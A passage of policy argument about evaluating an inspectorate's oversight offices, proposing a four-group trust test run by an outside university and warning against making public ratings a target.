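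This is a good argument against making ratings a target. Nobody's pay or budget should depend on them, and if the Inspectorate can afford either a second evaluator or a survey, it should hire the evaluator. But if hospital staff cannot tell a sound office from one that the companies control, they may ignore its warnings, and the office can then fail to protect anyone.

The four-group test measures how much more people trust the good office than the bad one, rather than how popular the offices are. A friendlier logo might raise trust in both offices by 5 points, but the difference between them would stay the same. A poor result can also reveal a fault in the Inspectorate's own checks. If people trust the bad office as much as the good one after reading the observers' reports, the observers may have missed the planted faults, which a director would want to know even if they didn't care about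 public opinion.

An outside university should run the test and publish every result, so that the Inspectorate cannot keep adjusting the survey until the results look good. If the test shows that a measure is decorative, the Inspectorate should redesign it or drop it, even if the public likes it.
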